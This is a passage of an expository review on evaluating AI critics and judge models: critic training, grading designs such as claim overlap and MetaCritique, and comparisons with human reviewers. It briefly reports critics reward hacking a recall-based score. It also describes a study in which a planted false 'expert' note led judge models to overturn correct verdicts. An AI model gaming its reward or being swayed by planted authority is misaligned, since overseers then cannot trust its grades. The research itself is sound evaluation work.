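|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.4% | 2.5% | 23.1% | 61.2 |
| After training on sample critiques | 8.4% | 3.8% | 38.5% | 68.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 5.1% | 10.8% | 69.1 |

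The critic's verdicts improved almost entirely in the first stage, but revisions improved overall only in the second. After the first stage, the critic was better at telling right programs from wrong ones, yet its critiques led the reviser to break more of the right ones. The break rates are based on few programs, since only about one in thirteen was right at the start, but the overall pattern is clear. Tang, Xiang and colleagues saw the same split between verdicts and revisions when they trained *RefCritic*.

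A critic trained with one reviser can also help another, but not reliably. CTRL's critiques raised the CodeContests score of GPT-4o, a stronger model than the reviser used in training, from 20.6% to 23.0%, while GPT-4o's own critiques raised it to 21.0%. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o scored lower with CTRL's critiques (33.4%) than with its own (34.8%) or the untrained critic's (35.4%).

Xi and colleagues tried to improve verdicts and revisions together, after finding that rewards for revision alone made critics too cautious or too aggressive. Their method first rewards the critic only for correct verdicts. It then rewards successful revisions as well, while keeping a smaller reward for verdicts and a penalty for drifting too far from the first stage. The table gives results on MATH, a set of competition problems, for a model with 7 billion parameters:

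| Critic | Right after revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 45.7% | – |
| Trained on sample critiques | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Trained with CTRL's method | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Trained in two stages | 58.4% | 85.2% |

The gain of 12.7 points from the first row to the last may include the benefit of a second attempt, because the first row is not a direct revision. This doesn't affect the differences between critics, because every critic worked with the same kind of reviser. Xi and colleagues had trained that reviser to follow critiques faithfully, which probably made it more sensitive to their quality.

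Better verdicts could explain the whole advantage, since a critic that recognises right answers won't suggest changing them. To separate verdicts from advice, Xi and colleagues also ran a test in which an answer key, rather than the critic, supplied the verdict. The critic trained in two stages still did best, so its advice seems to have improved too. This doesn't show that the individual claims in its critiques were more accurate, because neither verdicts nor revised answers measure that.

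The 2026 website experiment also combined rewards for judgement and improvement. *ReCrit* trains the reviser rather than the critic. The model answers a scientific question, receives randomly chosen opposing, neutral or supportive feedback, then answers again. Its reward depends on whether it fixed a wrong answer, kept a right one, broke a right one or stayed wrong. This training could greatly lower the break rate by making models harder to mislead, without improving the critiques.

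### Isolating the critique

To find out how much a critique contributes, researchers need to change the critique while keeping the answer, the reviser and the grader the same. Different comparisons rule out different explanations:

| Compare critique-based revision with | Explanation this can rule out |
|---|---|
| Direct revision | The reviser only needed a second attempt |
| New answers using the same amount of computation | The extra computation did the work |
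| Revision after being told only "right" or "wrong" | The verdict did the work |
| Revision with a shuffled critique, written for a different answer | Any critical text would have helped |
| Revision with the corrected answer deleted from the critique | The reviser copied the answer |

Suppose a reviser fixes 25% of wrong answers without a critique, 30% with shuffled critiques and 40% with the real ones. Only the 10-percentage-point difference between real and shuffled critiques can be attributed to feedback specific to each answer. The break rate needs the same comparison, because an irrelevant critique may lead a reviser that tends to follow critiques to abandon right answers.

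A shuffled critique written for another answer to the same problem may still contain the right solution, while one written for a different problem may be so obviously irrelevant that the reviser ignores it. Using both kinds would give a better idea of the real critique's effect than using either alone.

Xie and colleagues made a comparison similar to the third row. When the reviser saw its program's raw test results, 9.0% of its revised programs were correct. When the model first turned those results into a critique, 11.8% were correct, and the revisions broke no program that was already correct. The critique added no new test results, so its benefit must have come from interpreting them or from the extra reasoning.

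Using a fixed reviser that is weaker than the critic also helps. If the reviser can rarely solve the problems alone, a high fix rate is unlikely to come from re-solving them. But a weak reviser is more likely to copy an answer from the critique. It may also fail to use good advice, so a low fix rate would be hard to interpret. The strongest design would remove corrected answers from the critiques, give the same critiques to a weak and a strong reviser, and report f and b for each.

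## Language models as graders of critiques

Chang and Geng's two judge models disagreed about whether critiques had improved the same answers. Researchers also have judge models grade the critiques themselves, mainly because people take so long to do it. Kim and colleagues' scientists spent nearly ten minutes on each criticism. Most judge models follow one of four designs:

- **Direct score.** The judge model reads the question, the answer and the critique, then gives a number, such as 1 to 7.
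- **Pairwise choice.** It reads two critiques of the same answer and picks the better one.
- **Comparison with a reference critique.** It also reads a trusted critique of the same answer, then scores the new critique relative to it or counts the claims they share.
- **Claim-by-claim check.** It splits the critique into separate claims, decides whether each is true, and checks how much of a reference critique they cover. A formula then turns these small decisions into a score.

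A model's choice between two texts can depend on which comes first. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) guarded against this in *CriticEval*, a benchmark for critics, by having each model compare two answers in both orders and giving credit only if it picked the better one both times. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, but Qwen-7B-Chat and Llama2-7B-Chat scored only 5.3%, which suggests that position often decided their choices. Models that choose between critiques need the same check.

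### Scores relative to a reference

Lan and colleagues mainly used GPT-4 to score single critiques against a reference. They produced and used the references in three steps:

1. GPT-4-turbo drafted a critique of each answer. For mathematics and programming, it could see the correct answer.
2. Human annotators checked and revised the draft.
3. GPT-4 read this reference alongside the critique under test, reasoned about them and gave a score from 1 to 10. The reference itself counted as an 8.

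To find out whether the references helped, Lan and colleagues had three experts score critiques written by four models. They then measured how closely each judge model's ranking of the critiques followed the experts', using Spearman correlation. On their scale, 0 means no relationship and 100 means identical rankings:

| Judge model | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 66.2 | 47.3 |
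| Qwen-1.5-72B | 39.0 | 22.4 |
| Claude Instant | 36.9 | 19.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3 | 16.4 |

The average for people was 79.0, so the references closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4-turbo and people. This is probably because a judge model without a reference has to find the answer's flaws itself before it can identify what a critique missed. Failing to mention an error was among the most common faults in the critiques. With a reference, the judge model can do much of the grading by comparing two texts. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly benefited, so a model must be fairly capable to make use of a reference.

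Agreement also depended on the subject. With references available, the correlation across all the models tested averaged 23.1 for critiques of mathematics and programming, but only 3.1 for critiques of translations, summaries and other ordinary language tasks. Weak models pull both averages down, and GPT-4 did much better overall. Still, if a judge model grades critiques of programs well, that is little reason to trust its grades for critiques of summaries, let alone of philosophical arguments.

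*MM-Critic* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same scoring method to tasks that combine images and text. GPT-4o wrote the reference critiques using a detailed checklist and a trusted answer, and GPT-4.1 graded other critiques against them. The references again counted as an 8, which the researchers treat as human level even though a model wrote them. Three critics averaged more than 8, led by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 8.5. GPT-4o averaged 7.5 when its own critiques were graded this way. A score above 8 therefore shows that GPT-4.1 rated a critique above GPT-4o's reference, not necessarily that the critique was better than an expert's.

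Zeng, Luo and colleagues cite case analyses as evidence that references make the grades more reliable. Cases can show how a reference corrects a grade, but measuring how well the grades agree with human judgment requires human scores for a representative sample, like those Lan and colleagues collected.

### Counting shared claims

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trains models to critique two answers before choosing the better one. To grade a critique, a judge model extracts the core arguments from it and from a human's critique, leaving out nitpicks, and measures how much the two sets overlap. This method is more transparent than a score out of 10, which doesn't show which parts of the critique it reflects.

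Suppose a critique of the file-access function makes five claims and the reference makes four:

| Claim in the critique | In the reference? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The test accepts "/safedir_private/keys.txt" | Yes | Yes |
| A caller can therefore read files outside "/safedir" | Yes | Yes |
| The function should compare paths with `commonpath` | Yes | Yes |
| Symbolic links can also bypass the test | No | Yes |
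| A path containing ".." can bypass the test | No | No |

The reference's fourth claim, that printed error messages could expose sensitive details, does not appear in the critique. With three matches, the scores are:

precision = 3/5 = 0.60

recall = 3/4 = 0.75

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

F1 combines precision and recall, so a low value of either pulls the score down. Precision here means the share of claims that appear in the reference, not the share that are correct. The claim about links is true and serious, yet it lowers the score as much as the invented flaw about "..".

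This matters in training because the critic gets the extra reward only when its F1 is above 0.5 and it has also chosen the better answer. F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of claims in both critiques, which is 6/9 here. If the critic added three more true and important claims that the reference lacks, F1 would drop to 6/12, or 0.5, and it would lose the reward. Using recall alone would remove this penalty, but a critic could then score well by making every complaint it could think of. The researchers chose F1 partly because recall tended to cause reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task well.

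For all its faults, overlap did much better than asking a judge model directly whether a critique was correct. The researchers compared both methods with their own labels for 49 critiques:

| Judge model | Accuracy when asked directly | Accuracy with overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.5% | 73.5% |

With only 49 critiques, the 95% interval for GPT-5 mini's 85.7% runs from about 73% to 93%. If 36 of the 49 critiques were flawed, approving every critique would give an accuracy of 26.5% and rejecting every critique would give 73.5%, which are exactly GPT-4o mini's two scores. This may be a coincidence, but without knowing the balance of labels, a reader can't distinguish an accuracy of 73.5% from blanket rejection.

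The researchers used the overlap method, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, to estimate how often models choose the better answer for poor reasons. The estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro's own choices was 26.1%. Some of the critiques counted as poor may have been sound but made different points from the human critique, so the true figure could be lower.

Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers also trained a second model to predict the reward for examples without them. When they left this reward model unchanged, its accuracy gradually fell because the critic was learning to write critiques unlike those the reward model had been trained to grade. Updating the reward model throughout training kept its accuracy high. A judge model validated on older critics may likewise be less accurate on newer ones.

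### Checking each claim

A judge model can avoid penalising true claims that are missing from the reference by checking their truth separately. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, call their version of this method MetaCritique. It has five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes its own answer to the question and its own critique of the answer under review. These serve as references.
2. GPT-4 splits the tested critique and the reference critique into "atomic information units", the smallest pieces that make sense by themselves.
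3. For each unit of the tested critique, GPT-4 decides whether it is true, using the question, the answer and the reference answer. The share of true units is the precision.
4. For each unit of the reference critique, GPT-4 decides whether the tested critique states or implies it. The share that it does is the recall.
5. A formula combines precision and recall as F1.

In the file-access example, four of the five claims are true, so precision rises from 0.60 to 0.80. Recall is still 0.75, and F1 becomes 0.77. The claim about links now raises precision, and only the false claim lowers it. But finding something that the reference missed still doesn't raise the critic's recall. Sun and colleagues note that recall is unsuitable for creative tasks, where good critiques can suggest many different improvements.

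Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 flawed answers to questions about reasoning, general knowledge and similar subjects. They left out tasks such as programming, where finding errors may require tools. Each answer had one human critique and two model-written ones. Two postgraduate students labelled the units, and a third reviewed their work. GPT-4 agreed with these labels 88% to 89% of the time on truth and 85% to 87% of the time on coverage. Another postgraduate, who labelled 100 units for comparison, did about as well.

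An accuracy of 88% still distorts the final score. Suppose GPT-4 judges true and false units equally well, with accuracy a. If a critic's real precision is p, its measured precision will be:

measured precision = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

If GPT-4 judges true and false claims with the same 88% accuracy, a critic whose claims are 90% true would score 0.80, and one whose claims are 70% true would score 0.65. The gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 15. If GPT-4 is instead better at recognising true claims than at catching false ones, the critic that invents more flaws benefits more from GPT-4's mistakes. This seems likely when the claims sound expert.

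For whole critiques, Sun and colleagues calculated how closely each method's scores followed scores based on the human labels. They used Pearson correlation, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship:

| Method, with GPT-4 as the judge model | Human-written critiques | Model-written critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score from 1 to 7 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Precision alone | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Recall alone | 0.84 | 0.83 |
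| F1 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The claim-by-claim method looks far better than a direct score, but the test favours it. The students labelled GPT-4's lists of units and used GPT-4's references, and Sun and colleagues turned the students' labels into scores with MetaCritique's own formula. If GPT-4's reference critique missed a serious flaw, neither the human nor the automatic score would reflect it. The direct scores were also compared with the formula's results, although the model that gave them was never asked to follow the formula. If the students had rated the critiques as a whole, the advantage might have been smaller.

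Two other checks are more independent. Human raters gave GPT-4's reference answers and critiques an average of about 6.5 out of 7, so the references were probably good. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 revise answers using pairs of critiques, and human evaluators found that critiques with higher MetaCritique scores generally led to better revisions.

### Human assessments as an answer key

Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, collected human assessments of critiques that researchers could use to test judge models. The critiques concern AI agents, models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. The agents either handled requests from a shop's customers or analysed data by writing code. Three critics based on open-weight models (models that anyone can download) examined each step and explained any error they found. The paper calls these critics judges.

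Three professionals, each with more than ten years' experience in data science, assessed the critiques. For each one, they chose one of three labels:

| Label | Number of critiques | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Spot on: right step, sound explanation | 555 | 49% |
| Right step, poor explanation | 289 | 26% |
| Should not have flagged this step | 287 | 25% |

All three annotators labelled an initial batch of 15 runs. Their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa, much higher than the kappas of 0.12 to 0.31 in Kim and colleagues' study of scientific reviews. The three annotators had trained together and had only three labels to choose from. One person labelled each remaining run, which took 20 to 30 minutes.

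The annotators could see the whole run, but a critic was given only the part up to the step it was checking. Hindsight probably made the labels more accurate, but it may have made some reasonable warnings look unnecessary. The annotators also looked only at steps that a critic had flagged, so the labels can't be used to identify errors the critics missed.

According to the abstract of *Counsel*, the strongest critic flagged the right step about 88% of the time and explained the error soundly about 65% of the time. The published counts give slightly lower figures even for Qwen3-235B, which did best on both measures with 87% and 60%. But Qwen3-235B wrote only 248 critiques and identified far fewer faulty steps than GPT-OSS-120B did with high reasoning effort. GPT-OSS-120B scored 84% and 58% with high effort, and 59% and 35% with low effort. The extra reasoning made its critiques more accurate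 without increasing their number, which was slightly lower with high effort (430 against 453).

*Counsel*, by Pisupati and colleagues, provides human labels for testing judge models, but it leaves automated graders of critiques to future work and doesn't report how well they predict those labels. A judge model should at least beat the 49% agreement it would get by labelling every critique "spot on", or the 75% it would get by always answering yes if it only had to decide whether a step deserved flagging.

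Pisupati and colleagues also used the labels in a small trial. They put 20 earlier critiques into the instructions of an agent, or of a critic that could ask the agent to retry a step. The agent did significantly better in only one of the six conditions, where the critic received examples that people had labelled "spot on". The improvement was small, and one significant result in six is weak evidence, but it would make sense for a critic to learn more from good examples than from bad ones.

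### Length and detail

Judge models, like people, may favor long critiques. Zeng, Luo and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 tended to give higher scores to longer and more elaborate critiques. Lan and colleagues report no sign of this in GPT-4 when it had concise, human-revised references. The references might explain the difference, but the two studies also used different judge models and tasks.

As with human raters, a correlation with length doesn't prove bias, but some of Zeng, Luo and colleagues' results look suspicious. Two critics from the same family, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, gave the right verdict about equally often (82.9% and 83.4%), but the smaller model's critiques scored 8.2 and the larger one's 6.9. The smaller model's critiques may have been better explained, or just longer. A test with padded critiques would help separate these explanations.

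Claim-by-claim scoring can also favour detail, though for a different reason. In Sun and colleagues' study, human critiques averaged 3.3 units, compared with 8.1 for the models' critiques and 7.0 for GPT-4's references. If a person makes three true points, each matching one of seven units in a reference, precision is 1 but recall is 3/7, so F1 is 0.60. In the study's ranking of critics, people had the highest precision, at 83%, but a lower F1 than three of the four models. The points that people left out may have included both important ones and details that GPT-4 happened to include, but F1 gives every unit the same weight.

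### Familiar style and shared blind spots

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which judge models favoured their own output. In a critique benchmark, this preference could bias scores through the references as well as the grading. GPT-4-turbo drafted the references in *CriticEval*, and GPT-4 graded critiques by comparing them with those references. GPT-4-turbo scored 7.84 for its critiques of single answers, while the next-best model in the main comparison scored 6.03. GPT-4-turbo was probably the best critic, since its numerical ratings of answers also agreed best with people's. But its critiques may have scored somewhat higher because they resembled references that began as its own drafts.

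Other evidence for this bias is mixed. In *MM-Critic*, OpenAI models wrote the references and did the grading, but the three highest-scoring critics came from Google, Alibaba and Anthropic. Pisupati and colleagues found no significant sign that critics flagged fewer steps when the agent came from their own model family. That test compares how often critics flagged steps, so it could miss this bias if the agents in one family made more errors.

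A shared blind spot is more serious than a shared style because it can make an incomplete critique look complete. Suppose a critic and a judge model each miss 30% of serious flaws. The judge will detect 70% of the flaws the critic missed if their misses are independent, but none if they miss the same flaws. A model that grades its own critiques is presumably closer to the second case.

Asking the judge model to write its own reference may not help much with this. GPT-4 checked claims in model-written critiques with 88.0% accuracy when it wrote a reference answer first, and 81.5% when it didn't. Writing the answer first made checking easier, but it couldn't give GPT-4 knowledge that it lacked. References by human experts can supply that knowledge, and judge models from other families might. The second option is promising because Nguyen and colleagues found that different models miss different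 errors. Researchers could test it by measuring how often judge models from the critic's own family and from other families notice that the critic has missed a planted flaw.

### Deference to a stated verdict

A critique usually asserts that something is wrong, often confidently. A judge model that tends to accept such assertions will approve false critiques. Brown and colleagues studied this tendency in models that decide whether an agent completed its task. These models could check claims by inspecting files, querying databases and running code.

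Each model first judged every run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with one extra sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached a confident conclusion. The sentence always contradicted the model's first verdict. The table is based on the published counts for about 980 runs per model, and its second column covers only verdicts that were right at first:

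| Model | Right verdicts that became wrong | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 70.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 74.7% | 75.1% |

Opus 4.7 was the most accurate model without the note and the least accurate with it. Sonnet 4.6 changed about as many verdicts from wrong to right as from right to wrong when given the note, so its overall accuracy barely changed.

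The models often had the decisive evidence. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. A model that had seen the false note checked the database and found all 200 records, but deferred to the expert and failed the agent anyway. A panel of three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, attributed 75% of Opus 4.7's harmful changes and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's to this kind of deference. For the two Claude models, runs with more investigation had more harmful changes. This suggests that telling a model to look harder wouldn't be enough, though it doesn't show that investigation caused the errors, since harder cases may require more checking.

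In another experiment by Brown and colleagues, which is closer to the grading of critiques, Sonnet 4.6 read a failed run and marked which kinds of error from a fixed list it contained. When a note from a supposed expert stated that the run contained all of them, the model marked 46% to 65% of the kinds it previously left unmarked, depending on the grammar of the note. When the note only asked it to check for them, it marked 22% to 24%. In a separate comparison of wordings, "definitely" had nearly three times the effect of a hedge. A judge model may therefore give better grades to a critique whose complaints are worded as facts than to one with the same complaints worded tentatively. Brown and colleagues did not test this on critiques, and a judge model may give a critic less authority than a supposed expert. Notes that cited an earlier language model had about half the effect of notes that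 cited an expert, but the effect was still large.

The researchers tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The last column assumes that the model would get 75 of 100 verdicts right without the note, which is close to its actual accuracy:

| Remedy | Right verdicts spoiled | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 69 |
| Warn that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% | 74 |
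| Supply lessons drawn from the model's past runs | 8% | 13% | 72 |
| Require specific evidence for every criterion | 16% | 19% | 68 |
| Overturn failing verdicts that cite no observed failure | 16% | 29% | 70 |

The one-line warning worked best, but it removed more than half of the corrections. In this setup, where the note always contradicts the model, the warning increases accuracy only if the model is right more than about 58% of the time without the note. Requiring evidence made things slightly worse, because it prevented few harmful changes and many helpful ones. Some of the lost corrections were worth little, since only about a third of corrections came from better investigation. Brown and colleagues point out that they wrote the warning and the lessons knowing what kind of false note to expect, so both remedies might do worse against an unexpected kind.

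A judge model could assess the answer before it sees the critique, or read the critique's claims with the verdict and the critic's identity removed. Neither precaution would help with a false claim that the judge model cannot check.

### What a validation study must report

Researchers often trust a judge model because its scores correlate with human scores. The failures above show that a single correlation isn't enough. Before anyone relies on the scores, a validation study should report:

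- **Where the human labels came from.** People should assess at least some critiques without seeing the judge model's references, lists of claims or scores. Otherwise, part of the agreement may be built in, as it was for MetaCritique.
- **How well people agree with each other.** GPT-4-turbo's correlation of 66.2 means more beside the human average of 79.0.
- **What a trivial grader would score.** Approving every critique, rejecting every critique or preferring the longer one may already give a respectable result.
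- **Both kinds of error.** Accepting an invented flaw and rejecting a real one have different consequences, and overall accuracy hides which is more common. Missed flaws need their own test, with answers whose flaws experts know.
- **Separate results for each subject and critic.** These should include critics that are new to the judge model and critics from its own family. If a critic is learning from the scores, researchers should repeat the test during training.
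- **The effect of irrelevant changes.** The study should pad some critiques, reverse the order of pairs, make the tone more confident and add a false verdict, then report how often the grades change.
- **The number of critiques and the uncertainty.** A test on 49 critiques can reveal a very poor judge model, but it can't reliably separate two fairly good ones.

How accurate a judge model needs to be depends on how people will use its scores. When a benchmark averages thousands of grades to rank critics, random errors mostly cancel out, so even a moderate correlation may be enough. The judge needs to be more reliable when someone uses a single grade to decide whether to act on a critique. A bias towards long or confident critiques is a problem in both cases, because averaging more grades won't remove it.

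## Comparing model-written critiques with those of human experts

Ratings and catch rates can also show whether a model's critiques are better than a person's. The result depends heavily on who the person is and how much time they have. A model that writes better critiques than a rushed contractor may still do much worse than a specialist who has several hours.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose someone wants to know whether CriticGPT or a security engineer writes better critiques of programs like the file-access function. A fair test would meet these conditions:

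- Both critique the same programs. Otherwise, one of them may simply have had easier bugs to find.
- The raters don't know who wrote which critique.
- The critiques have a similar length and layout, so that neither sways the raters or reveals the writer.
- The study states how long the engineer had and how much computation the critic used. In five minutes, an engineer might notice only the problem with similar directory names, but an hour would leave time to test symbolic links as well.
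- The study describes the engineers, including how it recruited them and whether they used AI.
- Other people rate the critiques, and they know enough to check both.

Undeclared use of AI by reviewers has become a serious problem for comparisons based on peer review. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) cites a detector that classified about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, as fully AI-generated. A study that counts such reviews as human is partly comparing one model with another.

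### Two OpenAI studies with opposite results

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues compared their best critique-writing model with people and with models trained to follow instructions in general. Raters found the model's critiques of summaries helpful more often than the general models' critiques, but substantially less often than people's. The test included only answers in which people had found a flaw, which gave people an advantage.

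Two years later, McAleese and colleagues found the opposite for critiques of code. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors in 62.8% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs and in more than 80% on planted bugs. Even ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did.

Progress in language models probably explains part of the reversal, but the studies also differed in training method and task. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate critiques written by people, which makes it hard for the critic to outperform them, whereas CriticGPT was trained on ratings of its own critiques. The later task was also harder for people, because any careful reader can check a summary against a short text, but reviewing a program may require knowledge of a particular library.

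The contractors in the 2024 study came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4% of them.

McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to find out why people did worse, and give three reasons, starting with the most important:

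1. People made fewer comments when they worked without a model's help.
2. They sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a library.
3. Some of the planted bugs were very hard to spot.

The first reason has more to do with thoroughness than insight. The search used to produce CriticGPT's critiques forces it to keep commenting on new passages, but the contractors had no such requirement. A study could ask contractors for at least four comments each and measure how much of the gap remains.

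CriticGPT also had an advantage in the ratings because its training rewarded critiques that contractors from the same pool would like. This can't fully explain its ratings, since raters also preferred ChatGPT's critiques to the contractors' on planted bugs. The choice of bugs put the models at a disadvantage, because people had already caught the natural bugs and a model critic had sometimes missed the planted ones.

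The result is therefore good evidence about the people who were evaluating ChatGPT's answers at the time, which is what OpenAI most needed to know, but much weaker evidence about leading experts. McAleese and colleagues say it is "surely possible" to find people who could outperform their models. Adding a few cryptographers to the study would not have been enough to test this. The raters would also have to be experts, because the contractors who rated the critiques might not have recognised a cryptographer's better points.

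Professional training doesn't guarantee a better critique, however. In Recchia and colleagues' tests on medical questions, the best model named almost twice as many of the recorded errors as a clinician did, though the result for one clinician can't be generalized to the profession.

### People and models together

McAleese and colleagues also tested contractors paired with CriticGPT. Each contractor started with CriticGPT's critique already filled in and could edit it freely. Contractors commonly kept the model's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded comments or added their own.

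Raters preferred critiques by teams of contractors and CriticGPT to those by people working alone in 60.4% of comparisons. The teams' critiques were more comprehensive than those of people alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. Their false-alarm rate was between that of people alone and that of CriticGPT alone. These results would be expected if the contractors mostly deleted CriticGPT's comments, since that could reduce false alarms without finding more bugs.

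The paper's introduction makes a seemingly stronger claim, that teams surpassed what models achieve alone by writing more comprehensive critiques with fewer false alarms. The two accounts are compatible if the stronger claim is about critiques with equal rates of false alarms. To match the teams' rate, CriticGPT alone would have to write shorter critiques, which would lose some coverage.

It is less clear whether the teams wrote better critiques overall. CriticGPT alone beat unaided people slightly more often (62.8% of the time) than the teams did (60.4%), but the difference is within the margin of error. In Elo terms, these rates put CriticGPT about 18 points ahead, which predicts that it would beat the teams about 53% of the time. The ratings may undervalue the contractors' work, because raters can't give credit for the removal of an invented bug they wouldn't have noticed.

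### AI and human reviews of research papers

Peer review is a tougher human baseline because journals choose reviewers for their knowledge of the subject. Liang and colleagues made an influential early comparison using GPT-4. According to Lu and colleagues, GPT-4's comments overlapped with those of human reviewers about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlapped with each other.

Liang and colleagues also asked more than 300 researchers about GPT-4's feedback on their own papers. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that 57.4% found it helpful and 82.4% found it more beneficial than feedback from some human reviewers. The second figure is weak evidence of quality, because most researchers have probably received at least one useless review.

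Kim and colleagues provide much better evidence, because their scientists judged criticisms from both kinds of reviewer one by one. Three models each reviewed the same 82 manuscripts as the journals' reviewers, and could search the web and run the papers' code. For each paper, the scientist also chose the best and worst of the human reviewers:

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct criticisms (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Correct, significant and well supported |
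|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more significant. In the last column, GPT-5.2 has a statistically significant lead over the best human reviewer, and the other two models score about the same as that reviewer. This comparison is demanding because the scientists picked the best reviewer after reading all the reviews.

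However, the last column measures the quality of the average criticism, not how much useful criticism an author receives. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper and had instructions to raise only significant ones. Human reviewers had no such limit and made 8.8 on average, some of them about typos. The limit probably raised the models' percentages by making them leave out their weaker points, although Kim and colleagues regard it as a stricter bar for the models. The scientists judged that 544 criticisms from the best human reviewers met all three standards, compared with 259 from GPT-5.2. An author would therefore have received about twice as many useful criticisms from the best human reviewer as from GPT-5.2.

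The scientists' overall judgements suggest something closer to a tie. They judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as good as the best human review in 48.6% of cases, and at least as good as the worst in 73.4%. The other two models each matched or exceeded the best human review in just over 30% of cases.

The scientists could tell which criticisms came from AI, because the rating sheet labelled the AI reviewers and their criticisms had a distinctive layout, with a claim followed by quotations and comments. This knowledge could have made the scientists stricter or more generous. The layout probably helped the models' ratings for evidence, since it required them to quote the passages they were criticising. The reviews date from December 2025, so newer models may do better.

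Of the scientists' 260 comments about the models' weaknesses, 54 concerned ignorance of what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2, for example, complained that a particle physics paper didn't document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. This was true, but the scientist explained that CERN keeps such details internal and doesn't expect authors to publish them. Another 37 comments concerned information that a model called missing although the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air quality had ignored a known bias in climate models, when the paper described a correction for it.

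The models were better at laborious checks. Scientists praised them 45 times for statistical and methodological rigour and 28 times for inspecting a paper's code. One expert was impressed by the code inspection and admitted to not regularly inspecting code because it takes so long.

### A survey of a whole conference

AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave every paper in full review one AI review alongside at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the system, which reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, and a survey that received 5,834 responses from authors and committee members. Respondents rated AI reviews higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The differences on a scale from −2 to 2 included:

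| Criterion | Difference between AI and human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | AI better by 0.67 |
| Raises points not previously considered | AI better by 0.61 |
| Is thorough | AI better by 0.48 |
| Avoids overemphasising minor issues | Humans better by 0.38 |
| Avoids technical errors of its own | Humans better by 0.22 |
| Avoids wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Humans better by 0.11 |

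The pattern resembles Kim and colleagues' results, in which models were more thorough but also more often wrong. The survey is weaker evidence, however, because it measures only the impressions of people who chose to respond. The conference also labelled the AI reviews clearly.

Two other features may have made the AI reviews look better than they were. First, they contained no score or recommendation, so they avoided the resentment that Goldberg and colleagues found among authors whose reviewers recommended rejection. Second, authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rate more harshly than committee members, this would lower the human average more than the AI average. Biswas and colleagues found that authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

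Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught.

### Predicting a paper's fate

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares human and AI review scores with acceptance decisions for 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one review of each kind. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time, counting ties as half. For AI scores, the figure was 71%. The gap was smaller among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, at 80% for human scores and 75% for AI scores.

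The people making the decisions could presumably see these scores. If they trusted human reviews more, human scores would predict the decisions better even if model scores were equally accurate.

Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by having GPT-4o score finance papers from 2024 conferences and checking which ones appeared in one of three leading journals within two years. Papers that GPT-4o scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear there. Its scores for correctness and clear writing predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. With GPT-5, correctness scores again predicted publication, while originality and significance scores did not.

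Lu and colleagues conclude that models can check whether research is correct but not whether it is important. The second claim is less certain than it sounds, because only about 18 of the 276 papers (6.5%) reached the three journals. It also doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that models raised significant criticisms, because a reviewer can identify the most serious flaw in a paper without knowing whether the paper's question is important.

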